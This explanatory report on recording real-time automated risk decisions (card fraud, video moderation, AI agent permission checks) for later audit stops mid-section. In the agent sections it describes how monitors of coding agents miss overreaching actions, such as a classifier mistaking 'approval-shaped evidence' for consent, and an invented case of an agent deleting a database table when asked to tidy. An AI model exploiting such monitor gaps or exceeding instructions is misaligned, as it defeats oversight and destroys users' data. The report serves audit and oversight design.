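# Making real-time AI risk judgments auditable after the fact without slowing decisions

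## Decisions made in seconds and what an auditor needs later

A real-time risk judgment is a decision that software makes on its own, within seconds, about whether something is too dangerous to let through. Payment companies use these judgments to stop fraudulent card payments, online platforms use them to take down posts, and software companies now use them to control AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses what to do next. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text.

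People review most of these decisions days or months later, if at all, when a customer complains, a regulator asks a question or someone finds that a database table is missing. By then, much of what produced the decision has changed. The customer has made other payments, engineers have replaced the model, and someone has adjusted the rules. An auditor, meaning anyone who later has to establish why the system acted and whether it should have, therefore depends on what the system stored at the time. But storing that information takes time, and the decision can't be delayed for long.

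### Card payments

A fraud check decides whether a card payment goes through. A model takes inputs, called features, such as the amount, the country, how many payments the card made in the past hour, and whether the customer has used this device before. It uses them to compute a score for how risky the payment looks. The company's rules then turn the score into an outcome, usually by declining the payment if the score reaches a threshold.

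*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the payment company Ant International. Every card payment triggers one scoring request, which three services handle in turn. The first gathers the features and the recent history of the user, card and device; the history alone typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. The second runs the model, a neural network with about 7 billion parameters, in 47 milliseconds on average. The third combines the score with the rules then in force and returns the decision. The whole sequence has to finish within 250 milliseconds. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, has a limit of 200 milliseconds.

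The outcome depends on more than the score. Ant also applies an intervention budget, under which the platform acts against only 0.5% of transactions. If a budget like that sets the cut-off, the threshold can change with the traffic, and a payment that failed on Monday might have passed on Tuesday with the same score. Between 3 August and 14 October 2026, Ant also used three different fraud models to make live decisions on part of its traffic, and assigned payments to them at random. To tell which model declined a payment that September, an auditor needs the model version, an identifier for the exact trained model that computed the score.

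A customer whose payment fails usually contacts the merchant or the card issuer. The fraud team gets questions from the merchant or issuer, as well as from internal auditors and financial supervisors.

### Posts and videos

A moderation system decides whether a post stays up. Running a large model on every upload costs too much, so platforms put a cheap filter in front of it. At TikTok, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Filter-And-Refine*, report, the filter compares each new video with a bank of known risky ones and clears 97.5% of the traffic. A larger model, which takes in both images and text, judges the remainder. That model generates text, so the engineers put a yes-or-no question to it, take the raw numbers *y* and *n* that it assigns to the two answers, and convert them into a score:

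score = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

Only the gap between *y* and *n* matters. A gap of 1.39 gives a score of 0.80, and a gap of 1.45 gives 0.81.

*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that leaves a more readable record. One model writes a caption of the video, with attention to possible violations. A smaller model, working from the video frames and accompanying text, then outputs "Approve" or "Violation" together with the policy at issue. The caption is more useful to an auditor than a number alone, but it is still a model's output and it is incomplete. In the company's own test, the captions covered 54.3% of the violating events that human annotators had marked.

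Few published figures show how long moderation takes. *MatchLM2Lite* (2026), which detects copied videos on a large platform, takes less than 30 seconds from start to finish. Removal often comes later. According to Associated Press of Pakistan's *TikTok removes 184 mln videos globally, 22.5 mln in Pakistan*, TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them automatically, and took down 94.4% of violating content within 24 hours of upload.

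The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, gives users an explicit right to challenge moderation decisions. Platforms reversed almost 50 million of these decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also go to dispute bodies outside the courts, which overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, as eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports. People tend to pursue the cases they expect to win, so the 52% is not an error rate for moderation as a whole. It can be consistent with TikTok's own figure, relayed by Social Media Today, that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions proved correct.

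### Commands from AI agents

An agent acts on the world through tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function, such as a database query or a payment. Before a call runs, a permission check determines whether it is allowed.

Checks that apply fixed rules can be very fast. *AgentWall* (2026) averaged 0.2 milliseconds over nine test commands and took 0.1 milliseconds to refuse an instruction to delete a database table. Checks that weigh more context or call a separate service take longer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) puts reasoning about whether a call fits the agent's task at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Fixed-rule checks can also take that long. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds on a cloud server, excluding network time, and 174 on a local machine. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) measured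 medians from 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds on one laptop, depending on where the check sat. Shaw's figures are more useful here because they include the time taken to write the audit entry.

Other checks use a language model, because fixed rules cannot determine whether the user wanted the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. A first pass produces a single yes or no, and a slower pass reasons through the case only if the first flags the action. The full check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. Anthropic's engineers found that in most of the misses they examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated "approval-shaped evidence" as consent. For instance, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting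 its history.

People catch fewer dangerous commands than an automatic check does, at least when they are tired of clicking. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic made the check the default for most of its plans that August. As a result, for many sessions no person can later say why a command went through, because no person approved it.

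OpenAI's counterpart sends only some actions to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent may act freely. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied 7. A user can contest a denial immediately, since OpenAI's *Auto-review* documents a command that lets the user approve the exact refused action for one retry. When the reviewer approves an action, however, the data's owner, a security team or a customer can object only after the command has run.

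### Three running cases

Three invented cases recur from here on.

- **The payment.** A customer tries to pay 500 euros from a new device. The fraud model gives the payment a score of 0.80. The threshold for declining is 0.75, and the payment fails.
- **The video.** A moderation model gives a video a score of 0.81 against a removal threshold of 0.80, and the platform removes it.
- **The table.** A user tells an agent to tidy a database. The agent asks to delete a table, an automatic check allows the call, and the table is gone.

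The decision on the video was close. If its score came from the formula above, the video would have stayed online had the gap between *y* and *n* been little more than 0.06 smaller. For the table, there may be no score to examine, only a yes, and the judgment depends on whether "tidy" covered "delete". An auditor also needs to know what information the check received. Anthropic's classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's own prose, partly so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. OpenAI's reviewer does get tool results. If an earlier query had shown that another program was still using the table, the agent would have had that information in either design, but only OpenAI's reviewer would have received it too.

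### Log, decision record, explanation

People use "log", "record" and "explanation" loosely for whatever a system leaves behind, and an audit can fail on the confusion.

An event log lists what happened and when. For the payment, it might show that a request arrived at 14:03:07.112, that the model service responded 103 milliseconds later and that the payment failed 6 milliseconds after that. This is good evidence that the system ran and how fast, but it doesn't show why the payment failed.

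A decision record stores what the system received for one decision, which model and rules applied, what resulted and when. For the payment, it holds the feature values, the model version, the score of 0.80 and the threshold in force at the time, 0.75. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but not how they applied a particular rule to that evidence. On Brandes's test, a log is enough instead of a decision record if nothing was in question, which is probably true of many of the 9,280 sandboxed actions in OpenAI's count.

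The record can refer to a file without containing it. Instead of a copy of the video, which would be bulky and perhaps illegal to keep, the record can hold a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the file. Changing even one bit of the file will almost certainly change its hash. An auditor who later obtains a copy of the video can compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one to check whether the system judged the same file.

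An explanation produced after a decision, such as "the payment failed mainly because the device was new", is a new claim about why the decision came out as it did. Someone may have derived it from the record, from the model or from neither. It may be accurate, but it needs to be tested separately.

### Grounds at the time

In American administrative law, a court reviewing a government agency's decision judges it on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Lawyers call this the *Chenery* rule, after a 1943 Supreme Court case. As Brandes recounts, the Court restated the rule in 2020, confining review to "the grounds that the agency invoked when it took the action" and treating reasons supplied afterwards as suspect. The agency may elaborate on a reason it gave at the time but may not add a new one. The Court argued that this keeps agencies accountable and spares courts and litigants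 from having to deal with reasons that keep changing.

The rule does not bind payment companies or video platforms, but the case for adopting it there is, if anything, stronger. An official can at least remember a decision and be questioned about that memory, whereas a fraud model retains nothing about a payment beyond what the surrounding software stored. Reasons are also easy to produce later, because an analyst who already knows what the complaint is about can try one explanation method after another, or ask a language model, until one gives a plausible answer. Brandes's point that a reader cannot tell a late but accurate record from a rationalisation applies fully here.

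The rule fits imperfectly, because a model has no grounds in the lawyer's sense. It has inputs, fixed numerical weights and an output, and someone has to calculate any explanation of that output separately. Some systems do this immediately and store reason codes, short standard labels for the main factors behind a score, but often only for the cases they flag. In one test, *KONTOGRAPH* explained 98 payments out of 2,000. If one of the other 1,902 later proves to be money laundering, someone has to work out afterwards why it passed. A workable version of the rule therefore requires the inputs, model version, threshold and rules to be saved at the moment of decision, and allows later explanations only if they are computed from those records. In the payment case, the company may explain months later how it determines that a device is new, but it may not cite the merchant's bad history if the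 model never received it.

### Four uses of a record

Brandes names four things a reader should be able to do with a decision record and derives from them ten questions the record must answer. Brandes supports the list with argument but did not test whether such records help readers do those four things better. The list is still a practical way to find out what a record lacks.

To explain the decision about the video, the auditor needs the score, the threshold and the policy that the platform applied, because a score of 0.81 can't be interpreted without the other two.

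The auditor also wants to limit what anyone can use the decision to justify. A declined payment doesn't establish that the customer is a fraudster, but a later system may well treat the customer as one if the record carries no warning. Similarly, permission to delete one table doesn't extend to other tables.

An auditor may also need to repeat the decision by running the stored inputs through the same model version and comparing the result with the stored score. Sometimes this is impossible because the model is gone or the decision involved a person's judgment. Brandes accepts a record that notes this and gives the reason, arguing that a reader who knows a judgment was involved is better off than one who assumes the decision was computed.

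Finally, anyone who wants to challenge the decision needs something specific to dispute and somewhere to send the challenge. The customer might show that the device was not new. Objecting won't restore the database owner's table, but if the record preserves the instruction to tidy word for word, the owner can dispute whether it covered deleting the table.

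## Choosing what to record for each decision

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses of a record, which are explaining a decision, limiting what it justifies, repeating it and challenging it. Each question has to pass a removal test. It stays on the list only if leaving it blank, with the other nine answered, would make at least one of the four uses impossible. Brandes calls the matter to be decided a claim and the result a status. In the payment case, the claim is that the payment is too risky to allow, and the status is "declined".

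| Question | Uses that fail without an answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Who asserted what? | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| 2. Why did the matter still need a decision? | Explain, limit |
| 3. What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, repeat, challenge |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four |
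| 7. What does the status not establish? | Limit |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Limit, challenge |
| 9. Can someone repeat the decision, and which parts can't they repeat? | Repeat |
| 10. Where can someone challenge it, and on what grounds? | Challenge |

An engineering team that keeps logs to fix bugs would probably think of questions 3 to 6 on its own. Questions 7 and 10 are easier to forget, because fixing a bug doesn't require knowing what a declined payment doesn't prove or where the customer can complain. The answers to those two questions are much the same for every decision of the same kind, so a payment company can write them once, give the text a version number, and store only that number with each payment.

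The removal test shows at most that each question is needed, not that the ten are enough. Brandes had also designed a record format earlier and wrote the questions with it in mind. For example, none of them covers when the record was written, which has a separate field in the format. That date matters because a record written three months after the decision is worth much less.

### What a format check can establish

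A company with millions of records will want software to check them, but software can check little beyond their form. Brandes therefore distinguishes four properties. Conformance means that the record has the right structure, no required answer is blank and its parts agree with one another. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use. A payment record whose rule field reads "fraud policy" can conform, but no reader could apply "fraud policy" to the inputs and get a result. Fidelity means that the record is true. A record that lists version 41 of the model when version 40 computed the score lacks fidelity, and nobody can discover that from the record alone. The merits are whether the decision was right. Brandes calls a record sufficient when it is adequate and true, whether or not the decision was right, because a sufficient record of a bad decision lets a reviewer find the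 mistake.

Brandes then tested how empty a record can be and still conform to the earlier format, which is a JSON Schema, a file that lists which fields a record must have and what type of value goes in each. Brandes took three invented records and replaced every value with the emptiest one the schema permits. The resulting records were still valid, even though all 19 fields for answers to the ten questions were blank, including the claim, the rule, the scope, the limits and the route of challenge.

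In a second test, Brandes made 164 altered copies of the three records, each with one defect. The schema rejected the 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. Of those, 60 had a blank answer, 23 lacked a field needed for their kind of decision, and 30 contained a contradiction, such as a rule that relies on evidence the record doesn't list. Brandes chose the defects and designed those 113 to pass, so 51 out of 164 is not a detection rate for real records. But a single blank record that passes is enough to show that a valid record can be useless.

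Brandes wrote three further checks, for blank answers, missing fields and contradictions, to catch the remaining defects, and they caught all of them. These checks take little effort and are worth adding. But Brandes also built two records that pass every check. One gives a false account of a dispute over a data label, reporting a split vote as unanimous. An auditor could discover this only by comparing the record with the labelling platform's own log. The other record is truthful, but the system it describes misapplied its rule. It flagged a change to a clinical trial as made after enrolment began, although the change came earlier according to the listed dates. Anyone who applied the stated rule to those dates would notice the error.

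Stock wording also passes the checks. All five example records supplied with the format passed, although the records for a label dispute and a software admission had identical text on how to challenge the decision. Brandes found similar empty phrasing in published moderation statements. I would count shared text as a defect only when it would fit any decision, since every declined payment may have the same complaints address.

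### Inputs as they stood at the time

The answer to question 3 is lost fastest. A point-in-time value is an input as it stood when the system decided, and many of a fraud model's inputs change before the audit. The customer's device was new at 14:03 on the day of the payment. Suppose the customer then calls the bank, confirms the purchase and uses the same device for two months. An auditor who looks up the device in November finds a familiar one, and the decline looks like a malfunction.

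Companies often keep dated histories and expect to rebuild the model's inputs from them, but the rebuilt inputs can be wrong when data arrives late. Suppose a card was used for five payments between 13:03 and 14:03, but two of them reached the store that feeds the model only at 14:05. At 14:03 the model received a count of 3, while a query run in November for payments dated within that hour returns 5. To recover the count of 3, the company needs to record two times for every item, when it happened and when the model could first have received it. It must also keep the old entry whenever someone corrects one.

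Three hundred numerical inputs at four bytes each take up 1,200 bytes, which is small enough to copy into every record. Long payment histories and video files are too large for that, so the record needs a hash and a reference to a copy that nobody will alter. The copy is necessary because a hash can't be used to recover a lost file.

The record should also show which inputs were missing. A system with 250 milliseconds to answer may use a default value of 0 if the payment history lookup takes too long. Without a separate marker, a reviewer can't tell whether that 0 means no payments in the past hour or no answer from the history service.

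### The other fields

The model version has to cover both the model and the code that prepares its inputs. The threshold needs a separate version because a company can change it without changing the model. Storing the threshold's value as well is safer, particularly where a budget such as Ant's makes it change with traffic. The policy version should let an auditor retrieve the wording in force at the time of the decision. A platform can rewrite its rule on dangerous acts without renaming it, and an auditor who reads the current page would then judge a video by a rule that did not exist when the platform removed it.

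The record should store unrounded scores. If the removal threshold is 0.80, a score rounded to 0.80 could have been 0.796, which leaves the video up, or 0.804, which takes it down. If a model computes its score from two raw numbers, as TikTok's does, the record can include both numbers.

The outcome field should record what the system ordered separately from what happened, since a payment service may fail to carry out an instruction. If a person overrides the system, the field has to keep the original outcome beside the new one, with the person's identity and the time. If nobody reviewed the decision, the field should contain "none", because a blank could also mean the software failed to log the review.

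Recording who oversaw a decision can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed a logging tool partly to prepare for the EU's AI Act. The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which individual had overseen it. Identifying that person would have required changes to the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy. Recording a staff number and keeping the names in a separate, more restricted file would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it.

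A record needs at least three timestamps: when the request arrived, when the system decided and when the software wrote the record. One of Brandes's checks flags any record made more than 24 hours after its decision. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, requires timestamps to be precise enough for the type of event and requires a justification of that precision in the technical documentation. Timestamps in whole seconds are too coarse to show the order of steps in a decision that takes 109 milliseconds.

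The authority field records who had authority over the decision, which may not be the person or system that made it. If software declines a payment under rules that the company's fraud team approved, the field names the fraud team.

Numbering each version of the record format also helps. The ISO/IEC draft notes that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running, so they will add and remove fields over time. An auditor who finds no device field in a record from March needs to know whether the software left it out or the field did not exist yet.

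### The payment and the video written out

With these fields, the records for the first two running cases could look like this. Details not already in the cases are invented.

| Field | Payment | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fraud check: too risky to allow | Moderation model: breaks the rule on dangerous acts |
| Why it needed a decision | Card on no block list or allow list | No match with a known risky video |
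| Inputs | 500 euros; new device; 3 payments in the past hour | Hash of the file and of its caption |
| Model version | Fraud model 41 | Moderation model 17 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.81 (*y* = 2.10, *n* = 0.65) |
| Threshold | 0.75, threshold set 12 | 0.80, threshold set 5 |
| Rule | Decline at or above the threshold; rules version 30 | Remove at or above the threshold; policy version 8 |
| Outcome and scope | Declined; this payment only | Removed everywhere, with no end date |
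| Human override | None; nobody reviewed it | None; nobody reviewed it |
| Time (UTC) | 14 September 2026; request 14:03:07.112, decision 14:03:07.221 | 14 September 2026; upload 09:15:02, decision 09:15:20 |
| Authority | Rules approved by the fraud team | Platform's terms of service |
| Does not establish | That the customer committed fraud | That the video is illegal |
| Depends on | Device lookup being correct | No exception for news footage applying |
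| Repeatable | Yes, with model 41 and these inputs | Yes, while a copy of the file exists |
| Challenge | Card issuer; for example, the device was not new | Complaint form; for example, the video is news footage |

If the payment record omits "new device", question 3 has no reliable answer. An auditor can still see from the score, threshold and rule that 0.80 exceeded 0.75. But nobody can recompute the 0.80, and a customer who insists that the device was familiar has no device entry to dispute.

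Without the human override field, the video record would leave question 4 open. The model produced a score of 0.81, but a moderator might have looked at the video and confirmed the removal, in which case a person decided. That is unlikely because only eighteen seconds passed between upload and decision. If the gap had been two hours, the timestamps would not have helped.

### Recording what an agent did

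An agent's decision has no fixed list of inputs. The command it proposes can also differ from the command that runs, and the result can differ from both. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every action. The right-hand column fills them in for the deleted table, again with invented details.

| Field | What it holds | The deleted table |
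|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Database tool; delete the table "orders_old" |
| Policy evaluation | The checks that ran, their verdicts and the policy version | Automatic check: allow; policy version 3 |
| Human approval | Who approved, what prompt they saw and when | None |
| Execution | The exact command sent to the tool | The database's delete command for "orders_old" |
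| Effects | The returned value, the change or the error | Success; table gone |
| Context provenance | Retrieved sources with hashes, earlier tool outputs, and the environment | Result of an earlier query, with its hash; live database |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, the tool wrappers and any add-ons | Three hashes |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked, a link to its log entry, and the authority it passed on | No other agent involved |

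The intent field holds the proposed action but not the model's reasoning text, partly because providers may forbid logging that text and its form varies between models. The recorder is also not guaranteed to receive every action.

Recording each fact in its own field makes a log much easier to search. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched the text of a plain log for the safety check that had evaluated a harmful command, and only one of the 79 matches was correct. A search for delegated actions returned 13 matches, also with one correct. Looking up the same facts in structured fields returned only correct results. The gain may well be smaller in real investigations, because the researchers planted the failures, wrote the queries themselves, and compared structured fields with a basic log rather than a mature audit product.

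Of the ten questions, the eight fields answer those about material, rule and result well. They have no obvious place for the limits of a permission, the conditions it depends on, how to challenge the decision or, more surprisingly, the user's own instruction. Context provenance could be stretched to include the instruction, but its definition covers retrieved sources, tool outputs and the environment. The record of the deleted table needs a ninth field for the instruction, with the user's identity, the time and the exact words, such as "Please tidy the database."

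Without that ninth field, an auditor can't answer question 5. If policy version 3 allows a deletion only when the user has asked for it, the record would still show that the check ran and allowed the call, but not how the check got from the user's request to that decision. The policy evaluation should also list what the check received. Otherwise, with Anthropic's design, an auditor who finds the earlier query result in the context field could wrongly conclude that the check ignored it, when the check never received it.

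Choosing what to record is harder when one agent hands work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates five layers of authority: the user, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any helper agents, and the tool. For each call, the paper's question is whose authority the agent is using, for what task and through which chain of delegation. A valid database password doesn't answer that. If the main agent had told a helper to "free up space" and the helper had deleted the table, the record would need both instructions to show where the task grew. Existing logs often lack this information. According to a draft log format submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, current failings include logs that don't link actions to the agent's identity and lack the session structure needed to rebuild a chain of decisions.

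Most logs contain system events: inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures happen between people and the system, when nobody is sure who was responsible for what, or when a person who was supposed to supervise did not. Its proposed format therefore records each transfer of authority, the system's intended and actual roles, when a person exercised oversight, how misunderstandings were corrected, and who owned the final decision. The paper supports the format with argument and two illustrations, an invented hiring process and a real dispute over advice from an Air Canada chatbot, but not with a trial involving auditors.

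I find the argument convincing, at least for approvals. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) reports that a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls for recording the approver's identity, the time, the parameters of the action and the outcome. A record could include all of these and still not show that the person clicked "yes" without reading, as many of Anthropic's testers presumably did when they let most of the planted commands through. Storing the prompt that the person saw, as Bindschaedler and colleagues propose, helps. Storing the time it appeared on the screen would also help, because an approval 0.4 seconds later is weak evidence that anyone considered the action.

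### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it lets companies choose most of the fields. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and letting the organisations that use it monitor its operation. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

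Article 12 does not apply yet. It was due to reach the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

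Two of the three running cases probably fall outside it. Annex III, as adopted in 2024, includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excepts those used to detect financial fraud. It has no entry for content moderation, and the nearest one covers systems meant to influence elections or how people vote. Because the 2026 regulation amended the Act, a company that relies on the fraud exception should confirm it in the consolidated text. The exception also depends on the system's purpose. If a lender used the 0.80 from the declined payment in a loan decision, the system making that decision could be high-risk.

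Whether an agent's work is a listed use depends on the task. Screening job applicants is listed and tidying an ordinary company database is not, but the same agent might do both. *Agentic process evidence* leaves each organisation to determine whether a workflow is high-risk and whether the organisation is the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, or the deployer, which uses it.

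Even where Article 12 applies, a log that satisfies it may have too little detail to support the human oversight that Article 14 of the Act separately requires. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14 is the better legal basis for demanding richer records. A log that can't show what a decision was based on can't serve as evidence that a person was able to oversee that decision. However, even a good record doesn't prove that anyone used it.

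Two standards are supposed to make Article 12 concrete, but neither is finished. ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard, describes AI logging in general. Its 2025 draft suggests that a log entry may contain a time, a source, a type of event, a severity label and the data itself, and lists a user's override as one type of event. prEN 18229-1 is the European draft that ties logging to the Act. If the EU cites the finished version in its Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

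*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. A project page at DIN, the German standards body, already uses the name "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", but the German version is still a final draft. In Europe, prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If those dates hold, companies will have about half a year to adapt before the December deadline.

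The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, also covers less than a decision record would. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A credit-scoring system could pass that test even if nobody could establish why it had refused a particular applicant.

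## Writing the record without delaying the decision

The fraud service in the running case took 109 milliseconds to decline the payment. Any time it spends saving the record before it answers adds to the customer's wait.

The time available for writing the record depends on the company. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for a decision, and fetching the history and running the model take about 100 of them. Security Boulevard's *Fraud Prevention Is a Latency Game* (2026) puts the usual budget at only 50 to 100 milliseconds for the whole decision, including data lookup and scoring. FICO's *Infographic* reports that its Falcon product needs 40 to 60 milliseconds to detect card fraud. A 16-millisecond disk write would fit easily into Ant's budget but would use about a third of a 50-millisecond one. The other two cases leave more room. The platform took eighteen seconds to remove the video, and a user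 who has asked an agent to tidy a database won't notice a delay of a few milliseconds.

### Before the answer and after it

The service has to copy the model's inputs before it answers, because they start to change immediately. For example, a declined payment may itself raise the count of recent attempts on the card. The copy should contain the exact values the model received and the versions of the model, threshold and rules, and it should be held in memory that nothing else will overwrite.

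The copy also needs a unique identifier, which the service should generate itself. PayPal's gateway for language-model traffic ignores identifiers that clients supply, so that no client can make two requests look like one. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the gateway builds its record of each request from values already in memory, so this step doesn't wait for a disk or a network.

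The system can do most of the remaining work after it answers: indexing the record, copying it to a data warehouse, hashing and signing records in batches, and computing an explanation. The difficult step is saving the record to disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that a system that answers before saving anything can't guarantee that the record will survive, because it could crash in the interval, however short. Beshane's system therefore returns each decision with a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached the disk.

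Companies have four main options, and the first three differ in where the record is when the answer goes out.

| Design | Delay before the answer | What a crash can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for remote storage | About 13 ms in one test, plus network time | No decision that the caller received, if the storage writes to disk before confirming |
| Write to local disk first | From 0.09 to 16 ms in two tests | Records not yet copied elsewhere, if the disk is lost |
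| Hand over to a queue | Microseconds, if the queue is in memory | Everything still in the queue |
| Keep only a sample | Almost none for most decisions | Little, but most records never existed |

### Waiting for remote storage

The safest design returns a decision only after a database confirms that it has stored the record. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested this on a service that allows or denies agents' tool calls. At 20 decisions a second, the server spent an average of 28.6 milliseconds on each decision, including 12.9 milliseconds saving the record. The flush, which forces data from memory onto the drive, took only about 2.5 of those 12.9 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent exchanging messages with the database and, probably, preparing the entry.

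The service saves one record at a time for each customer organisation, because every record includes a hash of the one before. One organisation could therefore get only about 58 decisions a second if 99% of the answers had to arrive within half a second. At that rate, a payment company making 5,000 decisions a second would need about 86 separate sequences of records. Shaw ran everything on one laptop, and a real network would slow the service further. Shaw estimates that adding 3 milliseconds to each exchange with the database would roughly halve the number of records the service could save per second.

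In return, the records were complete. Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or cut off parts of the system in 13 ways and sent it 155,946 requests in all. Clients received 125,112 decisions, and each had exactly one record. Shaw then let the database confirm each record before flushing it. This saved only 2.4 milliseconds per record, and over five crashes the database lost the records of seven decisions that clients had already received. The surviving records still passed every integrity check because the lost ones were the newest and left no visible gap.

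Waiting also produces records of decisions that came too late. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 answers took more than two seconds, by which time the client software would have timed out. Similarly, if the payment service stops waiting after 250 milliseconds and lets the payment through, but the fraud service finishes at 300 milliseconds and records a decline, the auditor would find a decline recorded for a payment that succeeded. The payment service therefore has to report what it did, and the record has to include that report.

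### Writing to local disk first

A faster option is to add the record to a file on the machine that made the decision and let another program copy it elsewhere. In Shaw's test, adding one line to a file took 0.001 milliseconds without a flush to the drive and 0.09 with one.

Beshane measured much slower flushes on a different computer. With four threads working at once, the median time to produce a signed record was 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the drive and 16 milliseconds when waiting for it. Waiting cut the rate from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. With a single thread, the median wait was about 4 milliseconds, and extra threads only lengthened it because they all needed the same lock. Operating systems and drives probably differ in how they handle flushes, so a company has to measure this on its own machines.

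Several records can share one flush, which databases call group commit. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) uses it in a log for AI agents. If a flush takes 4 milliseconds, a system making 5,000 decisions a second would write 20 records per flush. A record that arrives during one flush has to wait for the next, so its total delay would be between 4 and 8 milliseconds, assuming that flushing 20 records takes about as long as flushing one. This estimate suggests that even a slow drive could stay within a 50-millisecond budget.

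An unflushed record is still in the operating system's memory, so it survives a crash of the program but not a power cut. Flushing it to disk lets it survive a power cut too, but it exists on only one machine until the other program has copied it.

### Handing the record to a queue

Many systems put the record in a queue in the program's memory, answer at once, and let a background worker store it. This adds very little delay, but records can disappear without anyone noticing. PayPal's gateway first used such a queue for its usage records. It lost records when the queue was full, repeated delivery attempts failed, a server shut down, or a client disconnected early.

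PayPal's engineers moved the record to the access log of the proxy, the program that all traffic passes through. The proxy writes an entry for every request, including interrupted and rejected ones. If it crashes, a few seconds of entries can be lost, and if the whole machine fails, a few seconds more. Sasidharan and colleagues prefer this method because the loss is now small and has a known limit. That is reasonable for usage records, but at 5,000 payments a second, losing three seconds of entries would leave 15,000 decisions that nobody could reconstruct.

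A queue that keeps copies on several machines is safer. Kafka, a common system of this kind, can do without flushing data to disk because of how it recovers after a failure, according to Vanlightly, an engineer who has run such systems at large scale. Some other designs can lose data when machines crash simultaneously, and Vanlightly has seen a single bug bring down every machine in a group at about the same time. Kafka avoids that loss by leaving unflushed data in the operating system's memory instead of its own, but a power cut to all the machines would still erase the data.

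The amounts are easy to work out. At 5,000 decisions a second and 2 kilobytes per record:

5,000 × 2 kB = 10 MB per second

10 MB × 86,400 seconds = 864 GB per day

If the worker empties its buffer every 200 milliseconds, a crash can lose 1,000 records (5,000 per second × 0.2 seconds). The company makes 432 million decisions a day, so that is one in 432,000. But the lost records all come from the last moments before the crash, when the system was most likely to be malfunctioning, for example by using default values for inputs that arrived late.

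A logger can lose far more records to overload than to a crash. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) tested programs that log software's requests to a Linux server's operating system. Under heavy load, an earlier tamper-evident logger, QuickLog2, lost between 31% and 98% of its entries, depending on the task. The researchers' own logger, Nitro, lost between 0% and 2.2%. Nitro has each processor core sign its own entries and moves them through two buffers, one emptied every 200 milliseconds and the other every second. At 5,000 decisions a second, up to 6,000 records could be in those buffers when the machine crashed.

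The researchers compared 1,764 combinations of buffer sizes and intervals and found that emptying the buffers more often lost fewer entries but slowed the machine. They flooded the loggers on purpose, so the percentages don't predict what a fraud system would lose. The tests do show that a queue needs a counter for the records it drops, because otherwise nobody would know about the loss.

### Keeping only a sample

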